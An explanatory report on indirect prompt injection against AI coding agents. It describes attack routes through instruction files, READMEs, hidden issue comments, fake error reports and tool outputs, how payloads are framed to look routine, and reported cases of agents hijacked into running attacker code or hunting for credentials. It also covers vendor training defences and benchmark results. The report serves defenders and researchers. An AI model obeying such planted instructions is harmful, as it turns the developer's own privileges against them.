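# Prompt injection against coding agents and IDE assistants, and the limits of vendor patches

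## How a coding agent works and why text can take it over

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a software task. It reads files, calls tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), takes in the results, and continues until it has an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all work this way, whether in a terminal, a code editor or an automated build pipeline. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes three generations of programming aid: code completion from about 2020, chat assistants from 2022, and agents from 2024.

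Coding agents are especially vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the victim's machine, and the planted text can be plain English with no code. The attack works because of how an agent builds its input.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The rest of what a coding agent does happens in its harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic describes its own product this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A tool call is a structured request that the model writes, for instance to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, and the result is called the tool output.

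In a harmless example, a developer downloads someone else's open-source project and asks the agent to fix a function that returns the wrong date in leap years. The project's README, the file that introduces it to newcomers, explains how to run the tests. Further down, in a part the developer has never read, it also contains a request for AI assistants to create an empty file called hello.txt.

Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness would handle such a request. It does not send the developer's words alone. By the time the agent has opened the README, the model's input holds roughly the following:

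1. a system message, descriptions of the available tools, and base instructions for the model;
2. a message about the sandbox (operating-system limits on what the agent's commands can touch) and about when to ask the user for permission;
3. standing guidance that the harness collects from several sources;
4. the current folder and the type of shell;
5. the request to fix the leap-year bug;
6. the model's own tool call, a command that displays the README;
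7. the text of the README, including the sentence about hello.txt.

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for fragments of text. It then produces either a final answer or another tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the output and sends the longer sequence back to the model.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar session with the company's own software. The model runs the test suite and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and briefly reports that the bug is fixed. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls. The user may see none of the intermediate text unless a permission rule pauses the loop for approval.

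Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the old one unchanged, which saves computation. The README, once opened, therefore stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation into a summary. A planted sentence that has no effect when the model first reads it can still affect a later step.

Some repository text reaches the model without any tool call. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when a session starts, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and can read AGENTS.md, a counterpart for other agents, in its place. Developers write these instruction files for the model to follow. A downloaded project can therefore contain text the agent is supposed to obey as well as text it is only supposed to consult, and the same stranger may have written both.

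### Instructions and data in one channel

Older software had a version of this problem. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a command written in SQL, a database language, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the input separately from the command so that the database never interprets it as an instruction, whatever it contains.

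In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws the same parallel in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Language models do not receive data and instructions in separate channels, so an attacker can issue instructions through the data channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is harmful because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. A language model has nothing to parameterise, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, though this is an argued judgement about current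 models that nobody has proved.

Labels in the stream mark where text comes from. Bolin lists four roles in descending order of weight (system, developer, user, assistant), and the harness marks tool output as such. Vendors train their models to give each source its proper authority, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has to learn to act on them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models learn to tell roles apart by their labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on those activations. They then put tool labels around what real users had typed in 200 conversations. If the models relied on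 the labels, the classifier should have identified this as tool text. Across four models, it instead gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" no more than 20%, which showed that the models were representing the text by its style rather than its label.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, Ye and Cui's team kept the planted command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts when the model's internal representation of the command was least user-like, and in 70% when it was most user-like. The four probed models are mid-sized, from 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold unchanged for the largest commercial systems. This is still the best available account of what goes wrong inside the model, and it fits David C's description of a boundary that the system's designers assume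 exists but the model does not enforce.

Some researchers want to build the boundary into the model itself. An ordinary model converts a word into the same internal vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the vectors of data tokens, so that they differ from those of instruction tokens from the first layer onward. Models with this change scored better on tests of separation, but the results are far from a guarantee that a model will always keep instructions and data apart.

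Even a model that always knew where its text came from would still face the harder problem of deciding which instructions in that text to follow. To fix the leap-year bug, the agent *should* do what the README says about running the tests. The hello.txt request is in the same file, in the same grammar, and possibly by the same author. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more harmful version, in which a package's documentation lists a malicious download as a preparatory step in the normal test procedure, so nothing in the sentence looks like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts, more than crude orders to ignore earlier instructions.

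### Direct and indirect injection

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who types text meant to override the application designer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who alters a resource the application will read, such as a document or web page, and the victim is often the user. The README sentence is an indirect injection, as is every attack on coding agents that matters here, so "prompt injection" alone will mean the indirect kind.

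Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion engines, and noted that an attacker could place the injected text in code that a programmer imports from a public repository. They argued that when a model retrieves outside text and acts on it, processing that text resembles executing arbitrary code. This was partly a forecast, since few models in 2023 could take many actions.

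Willison also argues that prompt injection should be distinguished from jailbreaking, where users trick a model into producing something its vendor forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection embarrasses the vendor but isn't their problem.

### What the agent can reach

In the harmless case, the model outputs a request for a new file, the harness creates hello.txt, and the developer is at worst puzzled. A different sentence in the README could cause harm through the same steps.

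According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can use the files in the folder where a developer starts it, other files with permission, and the project's version history. It can also run any terminal command the developer could, and use any MCP servers the developer has connected (programs that offer tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol). On a programmer's machine, this usually includes access to the network and to secrets such as API keys and access tokens, which are often stored in ordinary files. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an attacker can get it to use privileges that the attacker lacks, and David C describes language models as "inherently confusable".

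Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a reader can reject the bad text a hijacked chatbot produces, whereas a hijacked coding agent has already run the command. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 planted instructions, each in an instruction file, across five real codebases. In each test they gave the agent a normal programming task and recorded the commands it executed. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The products and models date from 2025, several generations ago, so the percentages are weak evidence about the same tools today. Another finding is probably less dated. An agent told in general terms to look for cloud credentials first searched the entire disk, found this slow, and narrowed the search to the user's home folder without further guidance. The author of conventional malware has to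 foresee such obstacles, but here the attacker could state a goal and leave the problem-solving to the victim's own agent. A more capable model would presumably be better at it.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes when an agent is vulnerable to data theft: it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the bug-fix session, the developer's files are the private data, the README is the untrusted content, and any network request could carry the data out (exfiltration). A single connected tool can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues written by anyone, open private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

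The theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it. Vendors have mostly restricted the third, closing whichever outward path a researcher had just reported. All three are hard to remove from a coding agent because it is of little use without the developer's code, outside documentation, and a network connection for installing packages.

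NIST sorts the possible damage into loss of privacy, integrity and availability, and the trifecta covers only the first. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete a folder or add a flaw to code that the developer later publishes.

Some agents with all three ingredients may no longer be easy to attack. In August 2026 Willison discussed an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs. None of its 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an approval classifier, a second model that decides whether a proposed action may run. Willison would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about the danger, but he asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any classifier could catch the malicious-download case. His doubt seems fair, because the result is strong evidence of protection against attacks like those in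 the test set, but weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who studies the defence and adapts.

### Four places to intervene

A defender can act at four points between the README and the damage. The earliest is what the model reads. The harness could withhold the README or strip suspicious sentences from it, but then the agent may not know how to run the tests, and injected text can still reach the model by many other routes.

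The attack then depends on whether the model obeys the injected text. A well-trained model would treat the README's hello.txt request as information about the file's contents and continue working on the leap-year bug. But a model may resist on some attempts and not others, and Willison argues that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade because attackers can keep trying.

If the model obeys, the harness still checks whether the action is allowed. A permission filter (fixed rules about which commands can run without approval), the developer, or an approval classifier can block the creation of the file. But a refusal does not end the loop. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives the rejection as a tool output and typically tries a different approach.

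The last factor is what the action can reach. A sandbox that blocks the network and hides the developer's credentials limits the harm even when every earlier safeguard has failed, but only for the tools it covers. Bolin mentions that Codex's sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

In April 2026, Anthropic divided the system slightly differently, into model, harness, tools and environment, and warned that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through any of the other three. David C assumes that some malicious text will always get through, and so would put most of the effort into fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. David C's post also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. If this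 rule were applied strictly to the bug fix, the agent would have only an unknown stranger's rights after opening the README. That would be safe, but the agent could not fix the bug, because a stranger has no right to edit the developer's code.

Gaps in a product's safeguards often become public as CVEs, which are entries in a vulnerability catalogue. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The accompanying CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10, and current versions count 9.0 and above as critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

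## Where planted instructions enter: repository files, issues and tool outputs

Outside text reaches a coding agent in roughly four ways. The harness loads instruction files as guidance for the model. The model opens documentation and source code as it works. Issues (bug reports and requests on a project's page) and pull requests go to agents that sort, review or act on them. Tools return the rest, including web pages, replies from connected services and error messages from programs the agent has just run.

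| Entry point | How it reaches the model | Who can write there | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files and skills | The harness supplies them as guidance | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, authors of shared rule files | An ordinary text file, if they open it |
| Documentation and source code | The model opens them during the task | Maintainers, accepted contributors, authors of packages the project uses | Files that perhaps only the agent opens |
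| Issues, pull requests, comments | The harness or a tool fetches the raw text | On a public project, anyone with an account | A formatted page that leaves out hidden comments |
| Tool outputs | The harness appends them after a tool call | Whoever runs the service, or can put data into it | Often only the agent's account of what it did |

Outsiders can write most freely in issues, but models give more weight to instruction files by default. Outsiders can also put text in some tool outputs, where models readily follow the instructions they find.

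### Instruction files and skills

An attacker can get text into an instruction file by publishing a repository, getting a pull request accepted, or sharing a rule file that other developers copy. Such copying is common, and one collection of Cursor rules had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub when Liu, Zhao and colleagues used it to build AIShellJack for *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). AIShellJack is the test that produced the success rates of 41% to 84% given earlier.

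AIShellJack's 314 payloads cover 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The techniques include listing a machine's accounts, copying credentials and setting up a way to regain access later. Each payload is based on an existing security test. It describes the test's action in neutral words and adds framing that makes the action sound like a normal part of the job. Most payloads describe the action without giving the command, so the agent has to work it out.

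On the TypeScript codebase, one of the five, Cursor with automatic model selection carried out the attacker's action in 83.4% of attempts, and GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41.1%. Results differed between the products even with the same model, as Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 69.1% of attempts in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Across all five codebases, attacks on Cursor succeeded about 91% of the time when they surveyed the machine and about 56% when they sent data out, the lowest rate of any category.

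The team used models from 2025. It also turned on automatic approval for every command, so the figures measure what the models did without permission checks. The scoring counted a partial match with the intended command as a success, but this probably didn't inflate the results much. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action.

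In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the developer's wording hardly mattered. For each request, at least 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded, even when the request never mentioned the rule file. The attacker's framing mattered far more. Of two stripped-down versions, one never succeeded and the other succeeded once. In 2025, agents were therefore unlikely to act on a sentence in a rule file unless it looked as if it belonged there.

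Skills have the same weakness. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a developer installs so an agent can do a particular job. According to Liu and colleagues, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4%. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required a text file and a week-old GitHub account, and nobody reviewed it for security.

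### Documentation and source code

A README or source file has less standing than an instruction file, and an attack through one also depends on the model opening it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measure these two conditions separately:

attack success rate = reachability × compliance

Reachability is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the planted text, and compliance is the share of those sessions in which it then follows the planted instructions. The team collected 100 open-source repositories in ten programming languages, planted an instruction to run a harmless marker script, and asked an agent to explain the codebase. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source harness, running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

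When the planted instruction came at the start of the README, the attack's success depended on how modular the codebase was. The team scored modularity from 1 to 10, based on how far a codebase's logic spreads over separate, interacting parts. In the least modular group, the agent opened the README 92% of the time and followed the instruction in 48% of those cases, for a success rate of 44%. In the most modular group, it opened the README 86% of the time and followed the instruction in 31% of those cases, for a success rate of 26.5%.

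Day's team recommends modular code as a low-effort protection. This seems weak advice, because an attacker who publishes a repository can organise it however they like. The team also compared different projects, and attack success ranged from 22% in Java projects to 50% in Ruby ones, so something other than modularity may explain the difference.

Placement had a clearer effect. Text planted in source files succeeded 38% of the time when it was two folders deep, 24% at three and 8.5% at four, largely because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files. Within a README, compliance with a plain order fell from 8% near the top to 2% near the end. When the team surrounded the order with imitation role markers, text that resembles the labels separating a system message from other input, compliance instead rose from 6% near the top to 20% near the end. The harness had not treated the imitations as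 real labels, so this result fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's role from its style.

Compliance with instructions planted near the top of the README was 8% in one experiment and between 31% and 48% in another, which used more repositories. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, though all of them come from one model in one harness.

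Day and colleagues also found that AGENTS.md was the most effective of their three hiding places. Its authority can help defenders too. When they put a security policy there, attacks through the README fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. They suggest that harnesses scan instruction files for orders to run commands before loading them. That would be hard to do well, since telling an agent which commands to run is one of the main uses of these files.

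The developer's request also affects the risk. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied the user's input across 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 in 20 repositories. They put malicious code, or a call to it, in build or test files. This is prompt injection only in a loose sense, because the agent could cause the harm by running a file as its task required. An attack counted as successful if a dummy secret reached a mock server.

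Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when the task was setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The testing and bug-fixing runs used the same poisoned test files, but an agent fixing a bug inspects and edits code more selectively and may never execute them.

Reading the file did not reliably protect the user. Among runs in which the agent had read it, attacks succeeded in 51.3% of testing runs and 26.4% of set-up runs, and the agent raised a warning in 11.3% of testing runs and 35.7% of set-up runs. In one matched pair, the agent checked a package's configuration during set-up and spotted a suspicious entry. When asked to run the same project's tests, it treated a poisoned test file as infrastructure and ran it without comment. Zhu's team argues that the task determines whether the agent sees a file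 as something to audit or to execute. However, the set-up and testing attacks used different files, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

To vary the wording, the team rewrote each request in styles drawn from 635 real prompts on social media. Very terse requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. The paper explains this in two incompatible ways, saying that a vague request makes the agent explore more and find the poisoned file, and also that it makes the agent do less and stop before reaching it. The published example supports the second explanation, since the agent made 37 tool calls after the terse request and 52 after the ordinary one. Terse requests would be an odd defence, because the user also gets less work done.

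Zhu and colleagues also tested agents with no skills or rules, with ordinary productivity skills, and with added security rules. The security rules produced more warnings but no clear reduction in successful attacks. The agent often gave the warning after the malicious code had run. Running tests remained the riskiest task when the team tried GPT-5.5, OpenCode, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, although Claude Code was the most resistant overall.

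### Issues and pull requests

A project's maintainers write its README, which visitors' agents read. Strangers can write issues, however, and the maintainers' own agents read them, often while holding credentials for the project. The maintainers may not see everything their agents read, because anyone filing an issue on GitHub can include an HTML comment, which the web page does not display but which stays in the raw text an agent receives.

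In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people use this hidden space to address AI agents. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added some 47.6 million items, including comments and reviews, from a public archive that went back to August 2025. They separately scanned the READMEs of two million popular repositories.

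In a trial search for suspicious phrases, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. So Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text instead, and found it in 4.9 million of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Two language models in succession reduced these to 13,141 candidates. The researchers discarded the 60% whose hidden text came entirely from a template that GitHub had copied from the project itself. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, about 16 per million items searched.

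The classifier labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but reviewers checking by hand found that only 32 of them were. They also found 11 attacks that the classifier had put in a different category. An automated count of attacks would have been more than twenty times too high.

In the final count, 43 findings (2%) were attacks, which the researchers define as attempts to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests. Two thirds of the findings (1,519) were messages from projects to their own agents. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, for instance by asking an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves.

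Of the 43 attacks, nineteen sought credentials, sixteen tried to get an agent to do something for the attacker's benefit, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as its decision to let an issue through a check. Eleven of the sixteen were copies of one bait issue, posted from a single account to get passing agents to star and follow its repositories. Another attacker targeted a small Discord game whose owner had a coding agent build the features that players requested. One request contained a hidden instruction to give the player who sent it a secret bonus of a million points. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of large AI and cloud companies.

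Hostile text was even rarer in READMEs. Only four of the two million contained any, and those four held two distinct texts, each found in two READMEs. Published demonstrations often use invisible Unicode characters. These appeared in 1,777 READMEs, almost always for legitimate reasons such as emoji and Persian spelling, and only one README used them to instruct an agent.

One attack in 3.3 million items is a low rate, but it is a minimum because the study leaves out visible instructions and does not cover commit messages, source code or instruction files. It therefore cannot show whether attacks like those in AIShellJack are rare in practice. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks it found were still online and intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline, four of five recent models followed none, and a small, fast model followed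 eight.

The attacks showed no clear upward trend over the four months, but the projects' hidden messages to their own agents grew fivefold relative to GitHub's volume, which may matter more in the long run. In one system, agents post hidden notes to claim tasks, and anyone who can comment can post the same note. Forty-seven notes in ten projects recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and an outsider would have good reason to forge notes like these. Nakibly and Babo saw nobody copy a real note, but they did not audit whether the projects' software checks who wrote one.

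Removing every HTML comment before the agent reads an issue stopped all the replayed attacks, but it would also remove legitimate hidden notes. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only comments written by people outside the project, so that its own members and bots can still leave hidden notes.

### Tool outputs

Tool outputs vary most in who can write them. A web page's publisher controls its text. Liu and colleagues report that in Cursor before version 2.0, hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to run commands on the developer's machine without approval (CVE-2026-31854). Even a company's own monitoring service may hold text that strangers sent.

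In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, demonstrated this with a technique it called "agentjacking", which used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The address for sending reports to Sentry is public by design, because an app has to report crashes from its users' browsers. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet submitted false reports that looked like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, Sentry's MCP server returned the false report alongside real ones, and the agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

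The developer trusted Sentry, and the agent in effect extended that trust to anyone who could send Sentry a message. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when they were prompted to ignore untrusted data. According to TechSpective (2026), agents at more than 100 organisations acted on the false report in Tenet's controlled test, including one at a company worth about $250 billion. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose reporting addresses would accept such reports, but this is a weaker measure of the danger because an organisation is exposed only if it also connects an agent to Sentry.

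Sentry responded by adding a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. The filter can catch reports that resemble Tenet's, but it cannot solve the general problem, because error reports must contain outside text to be useful and the agent must act on them to fix anything.

These attacks may work so well partly because of when the text arrives. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed the same malicious text in a debugging document, in a log of the current failure, and in the live error reply that a service sent back to the agent. They told the agent where to look each time, so the text always entered its input. With GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded in 8.9% of runs from the document, 35.6% from the log and 93.3% from the live reply. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

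Each percentage comes from 45 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. An agent that has just hit an error needs a next step, and the reply contains one. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar with test files, where the agent's immediate goal affected how it interpreted the text it was reading.

The attacker in Fu's study needs more access than Tenet did. They must control a live part of the system under development, such as a colleague's backend service or a test server. This control lets them resend the message whenever the agent retries, or change it in response to what the agent has done. One of the ten attacks made agents repeat a pointless repair up to 100 times, and the successful runs used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task.

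Across five models in a simple research harness, the ten attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 runs. They succeeded less often against commercial products, at 61.3% for Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. Both products blocked some attacks completely, but rewording the messages partly restored the success rate. The application was a small to-do list built for the experiment, and the models were small or already dated, so the difference between document, log and live reply is more informative than the overall rates.

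Fu and colleagues then tried to prevent the attacks by changing the agent's prompt. With a general warning that error messages might be unsafe, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden operations reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. Many of the forbidden operations, such as changing a file's permissions, are sometimes the correct repair.

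An error message can also come from the downloaded project itself. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, describe a repository with no visibly hostile text. They asked Claude Code to get the project running. After a routine error, Claude Code followed the project's documented set-up step, which brought in hostile code from outside the repository. The attacker gained interactive control of the machine with the developer's access rights, while the terminal showed only normal progress messages.

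Claude Code had treated a set-up step as harmless because it was described that way. A person following the same notes would also have run the malicious code, so this is partly an ordinary malicious download in which an agent ran the commands. The agent makes it worse because it recovers from errors without pausing, and the developer may never look at the step that does the damage. Scanning the repository would not have found the hostile code, which was never in it.

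Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a set-up command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This would only work if the harness ran exactly the content it had shown. In their demonstration, the attacker could change the downloaded code at any time without touching the repository, so showing one copy and then fetching another to run would not protect users.

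## Training models to ignore planted instructions

An attack through a README or an error report works only if the model follows the planted instructions, so vendors train their models to ignore them. Attacks often succeeded in many earlier tests, including AIShellJack's, but those results come from models released in 2025. Newer models resist attacks much better, at least the kinds that existed when their vendors trained them.

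### How the training works

The basic method is to show a model many attacks and reward the right response. Google DeepMind (2025) described using this method on Gemini. An automated red-teaming system, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, generated planted instructions designed to extract sensitive information. Google then trained Gemini further on realistic scenarios containing these attacks, where the correct response was to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user had asked. For a coding agent, a training example might contain the request to fix the leap-year bug and the README with the planted sentence about hello.txt. Training would reward the model for fixing the bug without creating the extra file.

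Vendors also train models to rank instructions by role, from the system message down to the user, and to give tool output no authority of its own. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy doesn't determine which of a README's instructions serve the user's request, so the model still has to judge each case.

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful for training once the model resists them all. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attempt to keep producing new attacks by training an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defender models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled one piece of text, such as part of a local file or the output of a tool. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when its injection succeeded, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find different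 attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

The defenders had to complete the task because a model that ignored all tool output would resist every injection but be useless as an agent. OpenAI reports that the training left the model's normal capabilities intact and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

GPT-Red was also far better at attacking than people. OpenAI recreated scenarios from a public competition described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It then compared human attacks on GPT-5.1 with GPT-Red's. People found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red, which had not trained on them, found one in 84%. A model that withstands human testers may therefore still be easy to attack with a good automated tool.

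### Results in the system cards

Vendors publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from two September 2026 cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since succeeded these models. The Gemini figure, also from Anthropic's card, is for 3.7 Flash, which is older than Gemini 4.

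| Model | Test | Tries | Did the attacks adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, coding | 15 | No, fixed set | 0.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, tool use | 15 | No, fixed set | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, all tasks | 1 and 15 | No, fixed set | 0.1% and 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, all tasks | 15 | No, fixed set | 9.2% |
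| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios and earlier Claude models | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios; trained longer, on more varied attacks | 56.87% of tries, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red tests, indirect injection | Average per query | GPT-Red is built to revise its attacks | 0.21% |

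The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks submitted in its competitions, selecting ones that worked on several models and covered 37 scenarios. The 15-try figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Fable 5.1 did best, and most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection-specific safeguards, while other companies' public services may have included theirs. Anthropic also left out models that competition participants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark provides little evidence of how well Fable 5.1 would resist an attack tailored to it.

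Shade, also made by Gray Swan, is an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against the newer ones, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to Fable 5.1. Its results are much worse for Anthropic, mainly because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answered instead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a classifier to stop people from using it for hacking, and any request the classifier flags goes to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the original Shade test and about 64% in the stronger one.

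Every successful attack in both tests came through Opus 4.8, so a safeguard against misuse had weakened the protection against injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until it fixes this, users get the same fallback, so the higher rates apply to them. Fable 5.1 impressively resisted all 2,826 requests it answered in the stronger test, although the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left it with easier ones.

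Anthropic also tested its models with prompt injection probes, an added safeguard that inspects tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it. With probes on, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 2.05% for the original Shade and 12.80% for the stronger version. The stronger version still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is an average over queries, so it doesn't measure how many scenarios a persistent attacker would eventually break. It is still a large improvement on the 3.77% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI trained Astra using the GPT-Red approach and tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so a different kind of attacker might do better.

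The choice of test can reverse the ranking of models. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94%) than against Sol. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. Comparing Astra's 0.21% with Fable 5.1's 9.26% therefore gives almost no evidence about which model is safer.

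### From one try to many

A low success rate per try can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that all k tries fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^k

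If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.21%, the average rate for GPT-6 Astra, that chance is about 19%. To keep it below 1%, the vendor would need a success rate of about one in 10,000 per try.

Real tries are rarely independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so the formula is too pessimistic when p is an average over all of them. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of fifty and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 tries against a random scenario would succeed at least once only about 2% of the time, because 49 of the 50 scenarios are immune.

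The published results show this clustering. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the original Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its tries. If the tries were independent, 200 per scenario should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 13. VentureBeat reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical desktop without safeguards. A single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. If tries were independent, the success rate would reach 86% after ten, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Clustering is less reassuring if the attacker can identify the vulnerable tasks and concentrate on them.

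An attacker who learns from failures has a higher chance of eventually succeeding. If the success rate is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 3% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, compared with 63% at a constant 1%. But a defender who notices the failed attempts can stop the attack early, which reduces the number of attempts, k.

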